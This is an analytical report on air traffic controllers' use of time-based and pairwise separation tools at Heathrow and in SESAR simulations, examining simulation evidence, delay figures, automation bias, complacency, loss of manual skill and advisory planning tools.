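| Paris Charles de Gaulle | Reduced crosswind minima | European six-category scheme | Fewer, and none more than 0.25 miles short | 41.4 arrivals, up from 36.6 |
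| Vienna, with departures on the same runway | Time-based pairwise minima | Existing wake minima | Fewer large shortfalls, no more small ones | 0.01 per cent more movements (7.9 per cent more for the tool alone) |
| Copenhagen | Time-based ICAO minima | ICAO distances | Two in six runs, compared with four in three | 38.0 to 42.0 arrivals, compared with 36.8 to 38.8 |
| Paris, with close parallel runways | Time-based pairwise minima | European six-category scheme | No more than before | 2.5 more arrivals |
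| Barcelona | Reduced wind-dependent minima | ICAO distances | 4 per cent more | Not given for arrivals |

EUROCONTROL ran all of these except Barcelona, which the Spanish provider ENAIRE ran. The Austrian provider Austro Control helped with the mixed arrivals and departures, and eight other organisations, including NATS and Thales, sent representatives to briefings, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking.

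Most of these exercises changed the minima and introduced the tool at the same time. The 13 per cent rise in arrivals in the first Paris simulation therefore combines the effects of smaller minima and better spacing. To separate the two, EUROCONTROL used a computer simulation without controllers and compared the ITD with a tool that showed only the final target distance (FTD). The ITD added 0.3 to 0.9 arrivals an hour. The assessors have low confidence in that estimate, and the simulation did not test how well controllers would use the marks.

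The Copenhagen results depend heavily on one controller. Each of the three controllers worked one run without the tool and two with it. The first had four pairs of aircraft too close together without the tool and none with it. The other two had none without the tool, and each had one small shortfall with it. If the first controller were left out, the results would be slightly worse with the tool than without it.

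The simulator also put controllers at a greater disadvantage when they worked without the tool. They said that simulated aircraft slowed down differently from those at the real Copenhagen airport, so their experience of compression was a poorer guide than usual.

In Paris, 5 per cent of aircraft pairs on the southern approach were more than half a mile too close without the tool, and none were with it. But nobody was working as the tower controller for that approach, and in a real control room that controller would probably have sent some of those aircraft around before the gap became so small.

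Barcelona is the only exercise in the table in which gaps below the minimum became more common. Technical problems left only two usable comparisons, so the increase may be due to chance. The assessors concluded that safety had not worsened but asked for more runs to confirm it. The data support their request for more runs better than their conclusion about safety.

### What the controllers said

Controllers in the first Paris simulation reported less work and stress with the tool, and better awareness of the traffic. Tower controllers said they could spot a closing gap earlier. This supports the controller's authority by leaving more time for a speed instruction.

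Paris has two intermediate approach controllers, one for arrivals from the north and one for those from the south. In the same simulation, when they concentrated on the ITD marks, they did not systematically check the altitude of each other's aircraft, as they normally would. The assessors recorded this as an unresolved safety issue because two aircraft could come too close before either reached final approach. Measuring spacing on final approach would not detect that problem.

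In Copenhagen, controllers warned that using the tool might make them less aware of the distances between aircraft, and that they might then make mistakes if it failed. In the Paris exercise with close parallel runways, tower controllers considered the irregular flow of arrivals onto the second runway unacceptable on safety grounds. They were already busy with departures, other arrivals and aircraft crossing the runways. The assessors therefore judged the arrangement workable only for approach control.

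Researchers later combined the ORD tool with equipment that lets aircraft keep their own spacing, in two simulations of the airspace around Amsterdam Schiphol. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2023 summary, *Contextual note*, reports no increase in lost separation or go-arounds. However, the controllers felt they had too little time to monitor aircraft turning onto final approach and to intervene if necessary, a complaint that directly concerns their effective authority. The simulation had no runway controller, so the researchers could not fully examine situations that might end in a go-around.

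The SESAR Joint Undertaking acknowledges that the 2018–2019 series produced too little data for firm statistical conclusions, so it treats the numbers as trends and combines them with controllers' opinions and safety workshops. The trends are mostly consistent, which is fair evidence that controllers can space aircraft at least as well as before when the marks are correct.

No practical series of simulations could confirm that an airport will stay within the design limit for large shortfalls from ordinary causes. The limit is 40 per million approaches, or one in 25,000. At 40 landings an hour, a simulator would have to run for 625 hours to produce one such event on average. The airport therefore has to use its own records to check that it stays within the limit.

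### How SESAR assesses human performance

SESAR uses a separate assessment to decide whether people can work safely and effectively with a new tool. The assessors begin with four claims, which they call arguments, and look for evidence to support each one:

1. People's roles suit human abilities and limits.
2. The technical systems help people do their tasks.
3. The team's structure and communication help people do their tasks.
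4. The organisation has planned the transition, including training and acceptance by staff.

They then compare the existing way of working with the proposed one. For each difference, they record either an expected benefit or an issue that must be resolved before the change can help people as intended. They look for evidence in task analyses, prototype sessions, simulations and workshops. When the evidence reaches the level expected for that stage of research, they close the issue. They turn what they learn into design requirements or recommendations.

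The assessors might worry that tower controllers will read a gap requested for a departure as a wake minimum. They could test two differently shaped marks in a simulation, ask the controllers whether they could tell the marks apart, and then make different shapes a requirement. That would close the issue, but an airport would still have to build a display that meets the requirement.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V2* (2022) reports the results for the ORD tool. The assessors identified 146 issues and closed all of them. They found "no negative impact" compared with existing operations, and clear benefits for mental workload, time management, task organisation and the team's awareness of the traffic. According to the performance assessment, this work produced 147 requirements and 12 recommendations.

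The number of issues shows that the assessors looked at many parts of the job, but it is a weaker guide to how well the evidence resolved each one. The detailed log is in a separate spreadsheet. The report's results table has a heading for operation after a system failure, but its rows are empty. A reader of the report alone cannot trace a concern from the first discussion to the evidence that settled it.

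The simulators also could not reproduce some issues. Participants discussed these in workshops, and the assessors closed them on the "expert judgement" of operational and human-performance specialists. Experienced controllers can often recognise an impractical procedure without trying it. They are less able to predict whether they would notice an unexpected error while busy, because they learn what to look for when they discuss it. The report does not state how many of the 146 issues the assessors closed this way.

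The assessors were not independent of the project either. ENAIRE, Airbus, NATS and EUROCONTROL wrote the assessment, and EUROCONTROL, NATS and Heathrow Airport reviewed it. The space for external reviewers is blank. These organisations had helped to develop the concept, and NATS sells a tool of this kind to other airports. Their involvement does not make the findings wrong, and they had the necessary expertise and access to controllers. But a reviewer with no stake in the project might have asked for stronger evidence before closing some of the issues.

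The programme's other documents are less conclusive. The assessors recorded in their final checklist that end users had tried the tool in realistic conditions, including failures. According to the safety assessment, however, the exercises had not covered an unplanned return to category distances. In its 2023 summary, the SESAR Joint Undertaking calls for further study of controllers' possible loss of awareness and says developers must improve the tool's reliability before an airport introduces it.

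A closed issue is therefore best understood as one where the assessors had enough evidence, or a suitable requirement, to let the project move to its next stage. They expect the risks to become acceptable only after an airport has implemented the mandatory requirements and the feasible recommendations.

### Heathrow's headwind delays

The first figures from daily operation came within weeks of the tool's launch in March 2015. AIN's *Time-based Separation Pays Off at London Heathrow* (2015) reported a NATS comparison of two days with similar conditions. On 30 March, with a 35-knot headwind, Heathrow landed two more aircraft an hour than on 2 March, before the tool was introduced, and delays were half as long. The result matches the average gain in the simulations, but two days can differ in traffic and runway conditions as well as wind.

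NATS (2025) now gives a much larger figure, reporting that time-based separation has reduced headwind delays at Heathrow by more than 60 per cent. NATS's anniversary announcement, *Celebrating 10 years of Time-Based Separation, delivering environmental and operational benefits* (2025), puts the reduction at 62 per cent and adds that aircraft have spent 1.5 million fewer minutes in holding since 2015.

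The 62 per cent figure was published before the anniversary, in *Enhanced TBS adds resilience to Heathrow operations*, the industry body ADS's announcement of the version that allows for compression. There it referred to the original tool, which had saved more than 90,000 minutes of headwind delay a year. The figure is therefore evidence about the first version, not a new measurement covering ten years and several upgrades.

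The totals also depend on what each organisation counts. The SESAR Deployment Manager's *Time-Based Separation at Heathrow Airport* forecasts a saving of almost 100,000 minutes of flight time by 2030, which is a fifteenth of the holding time that NATS estimates the tool had already saved by 2025. These are different measures, but the gap is wide enough that neither figure is very informative without an explanation of how it was calculated.

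### Delays after pairwise separation

Heathrow introduced pairwise separation in December 2024. NATS compared January to May 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay per arrival | 5.55 minutes | 4.46 minutes |
| Arrivals with no delay | 17.8 per cent | 24.0 per cent |

Comparing the same months removes some seasonal differences, but weather, flight timing and the number of disruptions can still vary from year to year. NATS acknowledges that many factors influence performance. Its table does not adjust for them, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new minima.

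In a simulation before the launch, controllers in London's approach centre tried pairwise separation together with a smaller radar minimum and better predictions of runway occupancy. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that holding fell by an average of 14 seconds per flight. The change in landing capacity ranged from a loss of 0.2 aircraft an hour to a gain of 3.4, depending on the wind and the direction of landing. It also varied with how closely each controller followed the marks.

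The delay that NATS measured fell by 65 seconds per arrival, more than four times the saving in the simulation. The tool could still have caused most of this reduction, because a small increase in the landing rate can greatly reduce delay when the queue is long. If aircraft queued throughout the four hours of the morning peak, the 160th would land about seven and a half minutes earlier at the new landing rate than at the old one. An analyst would need to compare days with similar wind, traffic and runway use to find the tool's share.

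All these Heathrow results come from NATS or its partners. An independent analysis could repeat the comparison using radar tracks, recorded wind and airline schedules, and extend it into 2026 to see whether the improvement lasted.

Even a perfect comparison of delays would leave out most of what matters for the controller's authority. The figures do not include gaps below the minimum, wake turbulence reports, go-arounds, or how often controllers rejected a target and whether they were right to do so. If the targets were correct, controllers who followed them without question could achieve the same landing rate as controllers who checked them carefully.

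NATS uses operational data to improve the tool. In September 2025, it was reassessing how long different aircraft spend on the runway and planned to introduce the results in a trial. Such a review can find settings that are consistently too large or too small, but it happens long after a controller has acted on an individual target.

### Accuracy does not measure error detection

A controller who always places aircraft exactly on the mark gets the best possible score for accuracy, but any error in the mark becomes an equal error in spacing. In the earlier example of the 747 listed as an A321, a controller who puts the A320 exactly on its mark leaves the aircraft 1.2 miles too close.

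Spacing accuracy could therefore improve while error detection gets worse. The Heathrow tower controllers had less need to look up aircraft types once they had the marks, and controllers who rarely look up the type have less chance of noticing when it is wrong. Morris and colleagues sensibly concluded that the tool had to be very accurate and reliable because controllers trusted it so much. The good spacing results also depended on the marks being right.

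The Heathrow runs with incorrect landing orders and failed indicators came close to testing error detection, but they produced no separate published results. Such a trial would have to measure how many errors the controllers noticed and how quickly.

### A trial with wrong targets

In such a trial, working controllers would handle realistic traffic, and the researchers would occasionally insert a believable wrong target. The controllers would agree beforehand that faults might occur, but would not know when or of what kind. The faults from the earlier examples would suit the purpose:

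| Fault | Target shown | Correct target | Clue for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight plan lists the 747 as an A321 | 3.0 miles | 4.2 miles | The type the crew give on their first call |
| Tool keeps using a 30-knot headwind after it drops to 10 | 4.2 miles | 4.8 miles | The current wind on the screen |
| Nobody enters a late change in the landing order | 3.0 miles | 4.2 miles | The order of the aircraft on the screen |
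| Table holds the wrong pairwise minimum | 3.0 miles | 3.4 miles | None, unless the controller remembers the pair |

The researchers would record whether the controller noticed the fault, how far the aircraft was from the runway at that moment, and what the controller did. They would measure the final gap against the correct target, because the faulty target on the screen would make a bad gap look good. Noticing the error 10 miles from the runway should count for more than noticing it at 2 miles, because at 10 miles a speed instruction can still correct the gap.

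Trials would also need to count how often controllers rejected correct targets. A controller who distrusts every target will catch many faults but leave unnecessarily large gaps between aircraft. A second group should handle the same traffic without the tool, because unaided controllers make mistakes too, and a wrong aircraft type on a flight strip could mislead them just as easily. A fair comparison would count the unsafe gaps that remain with the tool and without it.

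Faults in the trial would have to be rare, or the controllers would start looking for them. At 40 landings an hour, one fault in three hours would affect one target in 120. That is still thousands of times more often than the safety assessment allows, which is two undetected wrong marks per million approaches. Controllers in daily operation might go years without seeing a wrong target, so they would probably notice a smaller share of faults than controllers in the trial.

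Because faults are rare, it is hard to collect enough data on how often controllers miss them. If twelve controllers each met one wrong target and all of them noticed it, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 5 per cent, 59 controllers would each have to meet one fault and notice it. Giving each controller several faults would take fewer people, but they would be suspicious after the first one.

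According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the organisers of the London pairwise simulation recommended that SESAR consider investigating how effective people are as a fallback when technology fails. They also wanted developers to review a window on the controllers' display that shows spacing status, to make sure it reliably gets a controller's attention when needed.

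## Over-reliance, trust and the loss of manual skill

### A countdown that covered only one rule

The closest documented case of controllers relying too heavily on a spacing tool comes from a twelve-day test of a departure countdown timer, which NATS ran in a simulator of the Heathrow tower in January and February 2019. The timer showed when the next aircraft could take off safely behind the wake of the previous one. Some pairs needed a longer interval because of their routes, but the timer accounted only for wake. According to the human-performance volume of the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-06 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022), controllers followed the countdown and overlooked the longer route spacing.

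Two aircraft that leave on the same or similar routes may need extra time between them, especially if the second is faster. If wake separation requires 80 seconds and the routes require two minutes, a timer that correctly counts only the wake interval will reach zero 40 seconds before the second aircraft may go.

Without a timer, the controller has to consider both rules and apply the longer interval. The timer counts down the interval for only one of them, and reaching zero looks like permission to go. Nothing on the timer draws attention to the route rule, so the controller has to remember it just as the wait appears to be over. This probably explains the error, although the assessors recorded it without testing its cause.

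The timer clearly reduced the controllers' mental workload. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Improved departure timing contributes to more predictable, safer operations at busy airports* adds that it gave them "additional thinking time". But some controllers missed the route rule, so freeing their attention does not ensure that they will direct it to what the tool leaves out.

Participants at a project workshop in October 2018 discussed early take-offs that would break the wake or route spacing, and controllers later made this error in the simulator. The assessors give no count, so the finding shows that working controllers can make this mistake but not how often they do.

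The safety volume of the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-06 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2022) puts a take-off that is too early for the route interval in the same severity class as one that is too early for the wake interval. It requires the longest of the wake, route and radar intervals to apply, and holds the controller who clears the take-off "ultimately responsible" for choosing it. Controllers are also expected to be "heavily reliant" on the tool for wake spacing, and the volume calls for software good enough to justify that. The design therefore treats this reliance as intended.

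The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that NATS later extended the tool to cover route spacing and tested it in a simulation of the Heathrow tower in September 2022. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, controllers at the time applied wake and route intervals in whole minutes, and the new tool allowed finer route intervals. The extension removes the problem found in 2019, but finer intervals are harder to remember, so controllers would depend on the tool for route spacing as well.

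### What an arrival indicator leaves out

Arrival indicators avoid the timer's specific fault because the final target distance (FTD) is already the largest of four limits, so the controller doesn't have to remember a second distance.

A controller can still overlook things outside the calculation, such as a crew's report that they will land unusually slowly or a gap that starts shrinking before the deceleration fix. The Paris controllers checked the altitudes of each other's aircraft less systematically, and combining the spacing limits in one mark does not help with that kind of lapse, because checking altitudes had nothing to do with spacing on final approach.

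Controllers may also be less likely to suspect an omission when a target distance accounts for more limits. A controller who knows that a timer covers only wake separation has a reason to check other rules, but one who knows that a mark combines four limits may reasonably assume that it covers everything, even if nobody updated the runway setting after heavy rain.

### Why people miss a reliable tool's errors

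Human-factors researchers began studying this kind of error long before airports had separation indicators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they did worse on the monitoring part of the task than people without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

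Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's cue and overlook information that contradicts it. On final approach, it could lead a controller to hear the crew say "747" and still bring the next aircraft up to a mark calculated for an A321, or to overlook an aircraft that is closing too slowly to trigger the catch-up alert.

Complacency is a failure to check automation often enough, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to do several tasks at once while automation handled one of them. People noticed fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they monitored it well when that was their only task.

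Controllers should therefore be most likely to miss a wrong mark during a rush, when they are busiest and the tool is most useful. They would also rarely see a wrong mark. Suppose a controller spaces 40 arrivals an hour for 250 hours a year, or 10,000 arrivals. At the design limit of two undetected wrong marks per million approaches, that controller would meet one every 50 years on average. A controller who wrongly suspected 1 per cent of correct marks would have 100 false suspicions a year. That is 5,000 for every undetected fault, so even a conscientious controller would learn to see checking as a waste of time.

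The third effect is that people can know too little about the situation when they have to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris found that people who had left decisions to an automated system understood the situation less well and responded more slowly after it failed. The problem was smaller when people still made part of the decision themselves. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide to evaluating digital assistants in aviation, lists this problem and complacency among the risks of poorly designed automation.

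A good objection to applying this last result to approach controllers is that they direct the traffic rather than passively monitor it. They turn every aircraft, choose its speed and watch how it responds, so they should know where the traffic is and what it is doing. The results for shared decisions support this objection, which is convincing as far as aircraft movement is concerned.

This argument is less convincing for the target distance, because the controller does not help calculate it. The theory would then predict that controllers have good awareness of positions and speeds but know less about the aircraft types and wind used to calculate each distance. In the 2012 Heathrow simulations, final approach controllers did know the aircraft types less well when they used the marks. Tower controllers may be more affected, because they mostly watch gaps that someone else has set up.

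### Trust and reliance in a NASA simulation

A controller may generally trust a tool but not follow its advice on a particular day, or may follow the advice without much trust because the job requires it. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) measured trust and reliance separately in a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center in January 2013.

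In a simulation, retired controllers had to deliver Atlanta arrivals close to their scheduled times, using software that calculated each aircraft's delay and advised on speeds. The researchers tested six conditions with different errors in the wind forecast and the predicted descents, including one without errors. Each condition had two 55-minute runs. Four controllers worked the test positions, but one stopped using the speed advice after the second run, so the analysis included only the other three.

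Hunt measured reliance by comparing the speed that the software advised with the speed that the controller issued. After each run, the controllers also rated eight statements about their trust in the system, such as whether it was reliable or made them wary. Their trust remained high throughout, with positive statements scoring almost four points more than negative ones on a seven-point scale.

In two of the six conditions, the controllers' changes to the advised speed were related to the delay on the screen. Hunt takes this as a sign that they adjusted their reliance on the software as its accuracy changed. Their trust ratings changed noticeably in only one of those two conditions, so Hunt concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

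The distinction is plausible, but three controllers are too few to establish it. The statistical tests also counted each person's answers to several statements as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A relationship that is statistically significant in two conditions but not in the other four doesn't prove that the controllers changed their approach between conditions.

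The controller who gave up on the speed advice may be the most useful case. NASA had asked all the controllers to use the software for as long as they could, but this one said the advice was "jumping all over the place", even in the runs without added errors. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call such neglect of a useful tool "disuse", and relying on a tool for more than it can do "misuse". An average trust score for the whole group could hide both.

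An airport that wants to know whether its controllers rely on the indicator sensibly should observe how they use it as well as ask whether they trust it. It could record how far behind the marks each controller places aircraft, and whether that distance changes when the wind alert appears or a crew reports an unusual speed. SafeTeam also advises combining several measures, because any single measure is likely to miss some relevant changes or pick up irrelevant ones.

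### How British controllers learn a tool's weak points

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulator sessions. They also held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing software agents for air traffic control.

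The controllers trusted their tools only partly. One described software that warned of possible conflicts when an aircraft was due to climb. At least half of the warnings were false, and the controller had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another, who had learned where to be careful, estimated that a tool was right 90 per cent of the time.

Controllers also learned from each other. They noticed which shortcuts colleagues used and discussed why. Different watches (groups that share a shift pattern) used the same equipment in different ways, and controllers valued working with people whose skills they knew and trusted. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful, provided controllers can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

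The study describes how a small group of controllers work and talk about their tools, but does not test how many errors they catch. Its lesson also applies poorly to target distances. A controller can see that a conflict warning was false when the two aircraft pass well apart. If a target distance is half a mile too short, the following aircraft will often land without encountering the wake, and the controller will not learn of the error. Controllers cannot tell each other about a weakness that none of them has noticed, so the provider would have to find such errors in its records and inform them.

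Controllers can also pick up mistaken habits from each other. If one watch always leaves a little more than the target distance and another always spaces aircraft exactly at it, new controllers may copy what they see without knowing whether the target already includes a buffer.

### The cost of relying too little

A controller who distrusts every target can stay safe by adding distance, but even a small addition can cancel the tool's benefit. International Airport Review's *Intelligent Approach delivers on time boost and carbon cuts with world first* reports a 3.2 per cent rise in Heathrow's morning landing rate after pairwise separation was introduced. The average time between landings therefore fell by only 2.8 seconds. At a ground speed of 130 knots, an aircraft flies about 0.1 nautical miles (190 metres) in that time.

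Starting from the new landing rate, extra room behind every arrival would have these effects at 130 knots:

| Extra room | Average time between landings | Landings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 seconds | 40.6 |
| 0.1 miles | 91.5 seconds | 39.3 |
| 0.25 miles | 95.7 seconds | 37.6 |
| 0.5 miles | 102.6 seconds | 35.1 |

This calculation assumes a continuous queue of arrivals, so it overstates the loss when traffic is lighter. But it shows that a little extra caution would undo the improvement. A tenth of a mile is also the largest increment the tool may use to display distances, and few controllers would consider it wasteful.

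The extra half mile would cover the 0.4-mile error in the earlier example, where the software reads the wrong pairwise minimum, but not the 1.2-mile error from a wrong aircraft type. It would also delay thousands of correctly spaced aircraft for each one it protected. Controllers do better to add room when they have a reason, such as a crew's report or an unusual wind. To do that, they need to know which conditions make the target less reliable.

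### Judging compression without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails. The situations left to them are also likely to be the difficult ones. With separation delivery tools, the skill most at risk is judging compression.

Heathrow's tool has allowed for compression since 2018, so controllers who qualified there later may never have judged compression unaided in busy live traffic. The fallback for when the marks disappear relies on their being able to do so.

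Suppose the marks vanish on a day with a 5-knot headwind, and a controller has to place an A320 behind a 747. The controller remembers the ICAO minimum of 5 miles and sets that gap when the 747 reaches the deceleration fix, 4 miles out. With the speeds from the earlier example, the gap shrinks by almost 0.8 miles before the 747 crosses the threshold, leaving the A320 4.2 miles behind. The controller recalled the rule correctly, but the A320 is still much too close because the rule does not account for compression.

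An experienced controller would have left more room without calculating it. That judgement depends on having seen many pairs of aircraft slow down in different winds. A controller who has always worked with an initial target distance (ITD) has seen the same aircraft, but has not needed to predict how far each gap would shrink.

The choice of display therefore affects skill as well as accuracy. If an airport shows only the FTD, controllers practise the judgement every day but make more errors. Showing the ITD reduces those errors, but controllers lose the daily practice. An airport could keep the ITD and have controllers practise without it in a simulator, where mistakes put no aircraft at risk.

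It is hard to say how quickly the skill fades. The 2012 Heathrow trials don't show this, because all the controllers in them had learned to space aircraft before the indicator existed. Research on pilots offers an indirect clue. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they often struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Judging compression is also a mental task, so it may be similarly vulnerable, though controllers and pilots do very different jobs.

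Heathrow could measure the effect directly by hiding the marks in a simulator and comparing controllers who qualified before and after 2018. If it repeated the test at different intervals after each controller's last practice, it could also find out how often controllers need refresher training.

### Training and refreshers

EU Regulation 2015/340, on controllers' licences, requires refresher training in standard practices, abnormal and emergency situations, and human factors. Each air navigation service provider sets the length and frequency of this training in a competence scheme that the national authority approves. A provider can include loss of the separation indicator among the abnormal situations, but how much its controllers practise for it depends largely on the local scheme.

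Training can concentrate on operating the software, as with the departure tool. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's safety requirements include training controllers to keep the take-off order, aircraft types, routes, line-up positions and take-off times correct. These skills help to prevent wrong intervals, but they don't prepare controllers to work without the timer. In the human-performance volume, the SESAR Joint Undertaking says controller training needs more detailed investigation before industry develops the tool for use.

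The European ATM Master Plan lists training and a safety assessment as separate steps in introducing runway occupancy spacing. A single course before the launch would teach controllers how the new spacing works, but it could not maintain a skill they stop using afterwards. The safety assessment of the arrival tool therefore calls for regular practice without the marks.

Practice in manual spacing should include losing the distance indicators in heavy traffic and a strong headwind, because spacing a few aircraft by hand in light traffic would do little more than refresh a controller's memory of the wake categories.

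### What controllers' associations ask for

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a general policy on automation that also applies to these tools. IFATCA wants automation to support controllers and leave them in control of the task. It also holds that controllers should not be liable for an incident caused by inaccurate data if they had no way to check the data.

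Under pairwise separation, a controller can check the aircraft type with the crew but cannot check the minimum, because nobody can memorise the minima. On IFATCA's view, a controller who follows a plausible but wrong pairwise target should not have to answer for the error in it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's rule is that controllers remain responsible for acting on a gap that is too small. This is compatible with IFATCA's view only if the controllers had a realistic chance of seeing that the gap was too small.

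The EGHD, a European expert group on the human side of air traffic management, wants changes to air traffic systems to take account of human requirements early and at the right stage (EGHD, 2022). Its position paper rests mainly on its members' views, gathered between September 2021 and June 2022. For separation delivery tools, the advice would mean choosing the display only after deciding which skills controllers must keep. Once an airport has trained a generation of controllers with the ITD, it may have few people left who can teach the older skill from experience.

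## Tools that advise on more than distance

A target distance indicator shows how much room to leave between aircraft, and the controller works out the turn and speeds that will produce that spacing. Other tools work out more of this for the controller, and a few research programs now control simulated traffic by themselves. The table orders these tools by how much of the decision the software makes.

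| The software supplies | The controller still decides | What is hardest to check |
|---|---|---|
| A required distance | When to turn, what speed to assign and whether to add room | The minimum and the wind behind the distance |
| The points where a turn would work | Which point to use, and the heading | The predicted path |
| A heading or speed | Whether to pass it on, change it or ignore it | The reason for the advice |
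| A full plan | Whether the plan suits the traffic as a whole | How each part depends on the others |
| The instructions themselves | Whether to step in | Whether the next instruction will come in time |

In the first four rows, a person still speaks to the pilot, so the controller's formal authority need not change. But with each row, the controller does less of the reasoning and has more of the software's reasoning to check.

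### Showing when to turn

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, think existing indicators help too late. In *Visual Interface for Time-Based Separation in Approach Air Traffic Control*, Dirkzwager, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) object that the Heathrow display supports controllers only in the "last, least flexible stage" of the approach. By then the aircraft has lined up with the runway and the controller can do little except adjust its speed, which affects its landing time much less than where it turned.

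The criticism is right that the initial target distance (ITD) mark in the SESAR design doesn't show the controller when to start the aircraft's last turn. But the mark can appear before that turn and show where the aircraft should end up, so help can begin earlier than the criticism suggests.

The Delft display helps controllers decide where to turn an aircraft towards the final approach. When the controller selects an aircraft flying parallel to the runway, in the opposite direction to landing, a row of dots appears ahead of it, one for every five seconds of flight. Green dots mark places where the turn should work. Red dots mark places where the turn would bring the aircraft too close to another, or make it meet the descent path from above, which is harder for the crew.

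When the controller points at a dot, the screen shows the heading to give and the path the aircraft would follow. A "ghost" marks where that aircraft would be when the one ahead lands. If the dot is red, the screen highlights the cause. The controller can try other headings with the mouse wheel and click to record a plan, which updates the dots for the other aircraft. The display does not recommend a dot, because the designers wanted to leave the controller in full control.

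Dirkzwager and colleagues compared this display with a version of Heathrow's, which they reconstructed from NATS videos and advice from Dutch experts. Their eight participants had taken a five-day course in air traffic control, but none was a working controller. After 75 minutes of training, each participant completed an easy and a hard run with each display. Each run lasted about 15 minutes and involved 11 arriving aircraft and a 25-knot wind.

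Landing rates were higher with the new display, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only two significant differences were that participants using the new display left less spare room between aircraft in the easy runs and brought aircraft onto final approach closer to the runway in the hard runs. Workload did not differ significantly.

The safety results were mixed. In the easy runs, participants let ten gaps fall below the minimum with the new display and seven with the other. In the hard runs, they let two fewer fall below it with the new display. Shortfalls with the new display were also smaller and briefer on average, and the researchers conclude that in this set-up it "certainly did not decrease safety". Eight novices and a net increase of one shortfall are too little evidence to be certain of this.

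Some participants took more risks because the display showed them that a tight turn would work. They then gave a speed instruction slightly late, and the gap became too small when the aircraft was too near the runway to correct it. The simulated pilots obeyed instantly, but real pilots take time to react, which could make the display considerably less accurate. The researchers calculated that starting the turn towards the runway five seconds late can delay the landing by up to 14 seconds in a strong wind, which is half a mile of spacing at 130 knots.

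How people used the display matters most for the controller's authority. The designers had left the options open, but some participants followed the predicted path as if it were advice, without looking for an alternative. Almost nobody frequently used the option to change the heading. A few said they trusted the tool "to do all the thinking for them". They paid less attention to aircraft types, as controllers had in the Heathrow simulations, and to aircraft they had already lined up.

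Two professional controllers from LVNL also tried the display. One used it mainly to confirm his own plans and found it more useful than the Heathrow version. The other wanted only the distance marker for now, and warned that more support makes a controller more passive and might delay corrections. Professionals may explore the options more than novices do, but two controllers are too small a sample to establish this.

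### Advising a heading or speed

The active version of NASA's Final Approach Spacing Tool gave controllers a specific heading or speed based on each aircraft's predicted path, rather than a set of options. Kupfer and colleagues list the format and timing of this advice among the tool's human-factors difficulties.

The Delft calculation helps explain why timing is difficult. An advised heading is right for a particular moment, and a controller who is talking to another crew may read it five seconds late. By then the advice may be wrong, although it looks the same. A controller who looks at a distance mark late can still see how far the aircraft is from it.

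The tools that American controllers used daily by 2011 left more of the choice to them. Regional control centres used the Traffic Management Advisor, which shows the arrival schedule on timelines, and approach controllers used the spacing cones.

NASA continued to test speed advice. In Kupfer and colleagues' simulation of arrivals at Los Angeles, five retired controllers worked 18 one-hour runs with three sets of tools. The simplest was a timeline of scheduled and estimated landing times. The second added "slot markers," circles showing where each aircraft should be at that moment to land on schedule. The third also suggested a speed for any aircraft more than five seconds off schedule, if the software could find one that would correct the error. In two-thirds of the runs, the wind forecast was wrong by 10 knots.

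The controllers kept to the schedule and maintained safe separation with all three. They preferred the slot markers without the suggested speeds, and found the speeds the least usable of the tools. Some of the suggested speeds were counterintuitive or did not fit what the controller was trying to do.

A wind error can quickly make such advice wrong. Suppose an aircraft has 20 miles to fly at a ground speed of 200 knots and is 20 seconds early. Slowing by about 10 knots would put it on time. If the headwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, the aircraft will arrive about 20 seconds late unless the software or the controller corrects the speed on the way.

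A slot marker shows the controller the error and lets them choose the remedy. A suggested speed gives a remedy without the reasons for it, so a controller who prefers another remedy has to work out which error the speed was meant to correct. The simulation tested one algorithm with five people, so it is stronger evidence against that form of advice than against advice in general. Still, its result is consistent with Hunt's later NASA study, in which one of four controllers gave up on the suggested speeds altogether.

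### Proposing a full plan

A route plan combines several of these decisions. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes software that finds a complete route for an aircraft through a sector of en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports. The software builds on displays that show controllers which actions are safe and leave the choice to them. The control centre at Maastricht began using one such display in 2024 to help controllers resolve conflicts.

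The planner lays a grid over the sector and works out which points the aircraft can reach without coming too close to other aircraft. It then searches for the route with the least delay, allowing several turns but keeping the path as straight as possible. An engineer can trace every step of the search and see which constraints ruled out the alternatives.

In tests on a Dutch sector, the fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a path, so a controller could try one alternative after another and see each route immediately. Another version took about 27 times as long but searched more possibilities, so it could find safe routes that the faster one missed.

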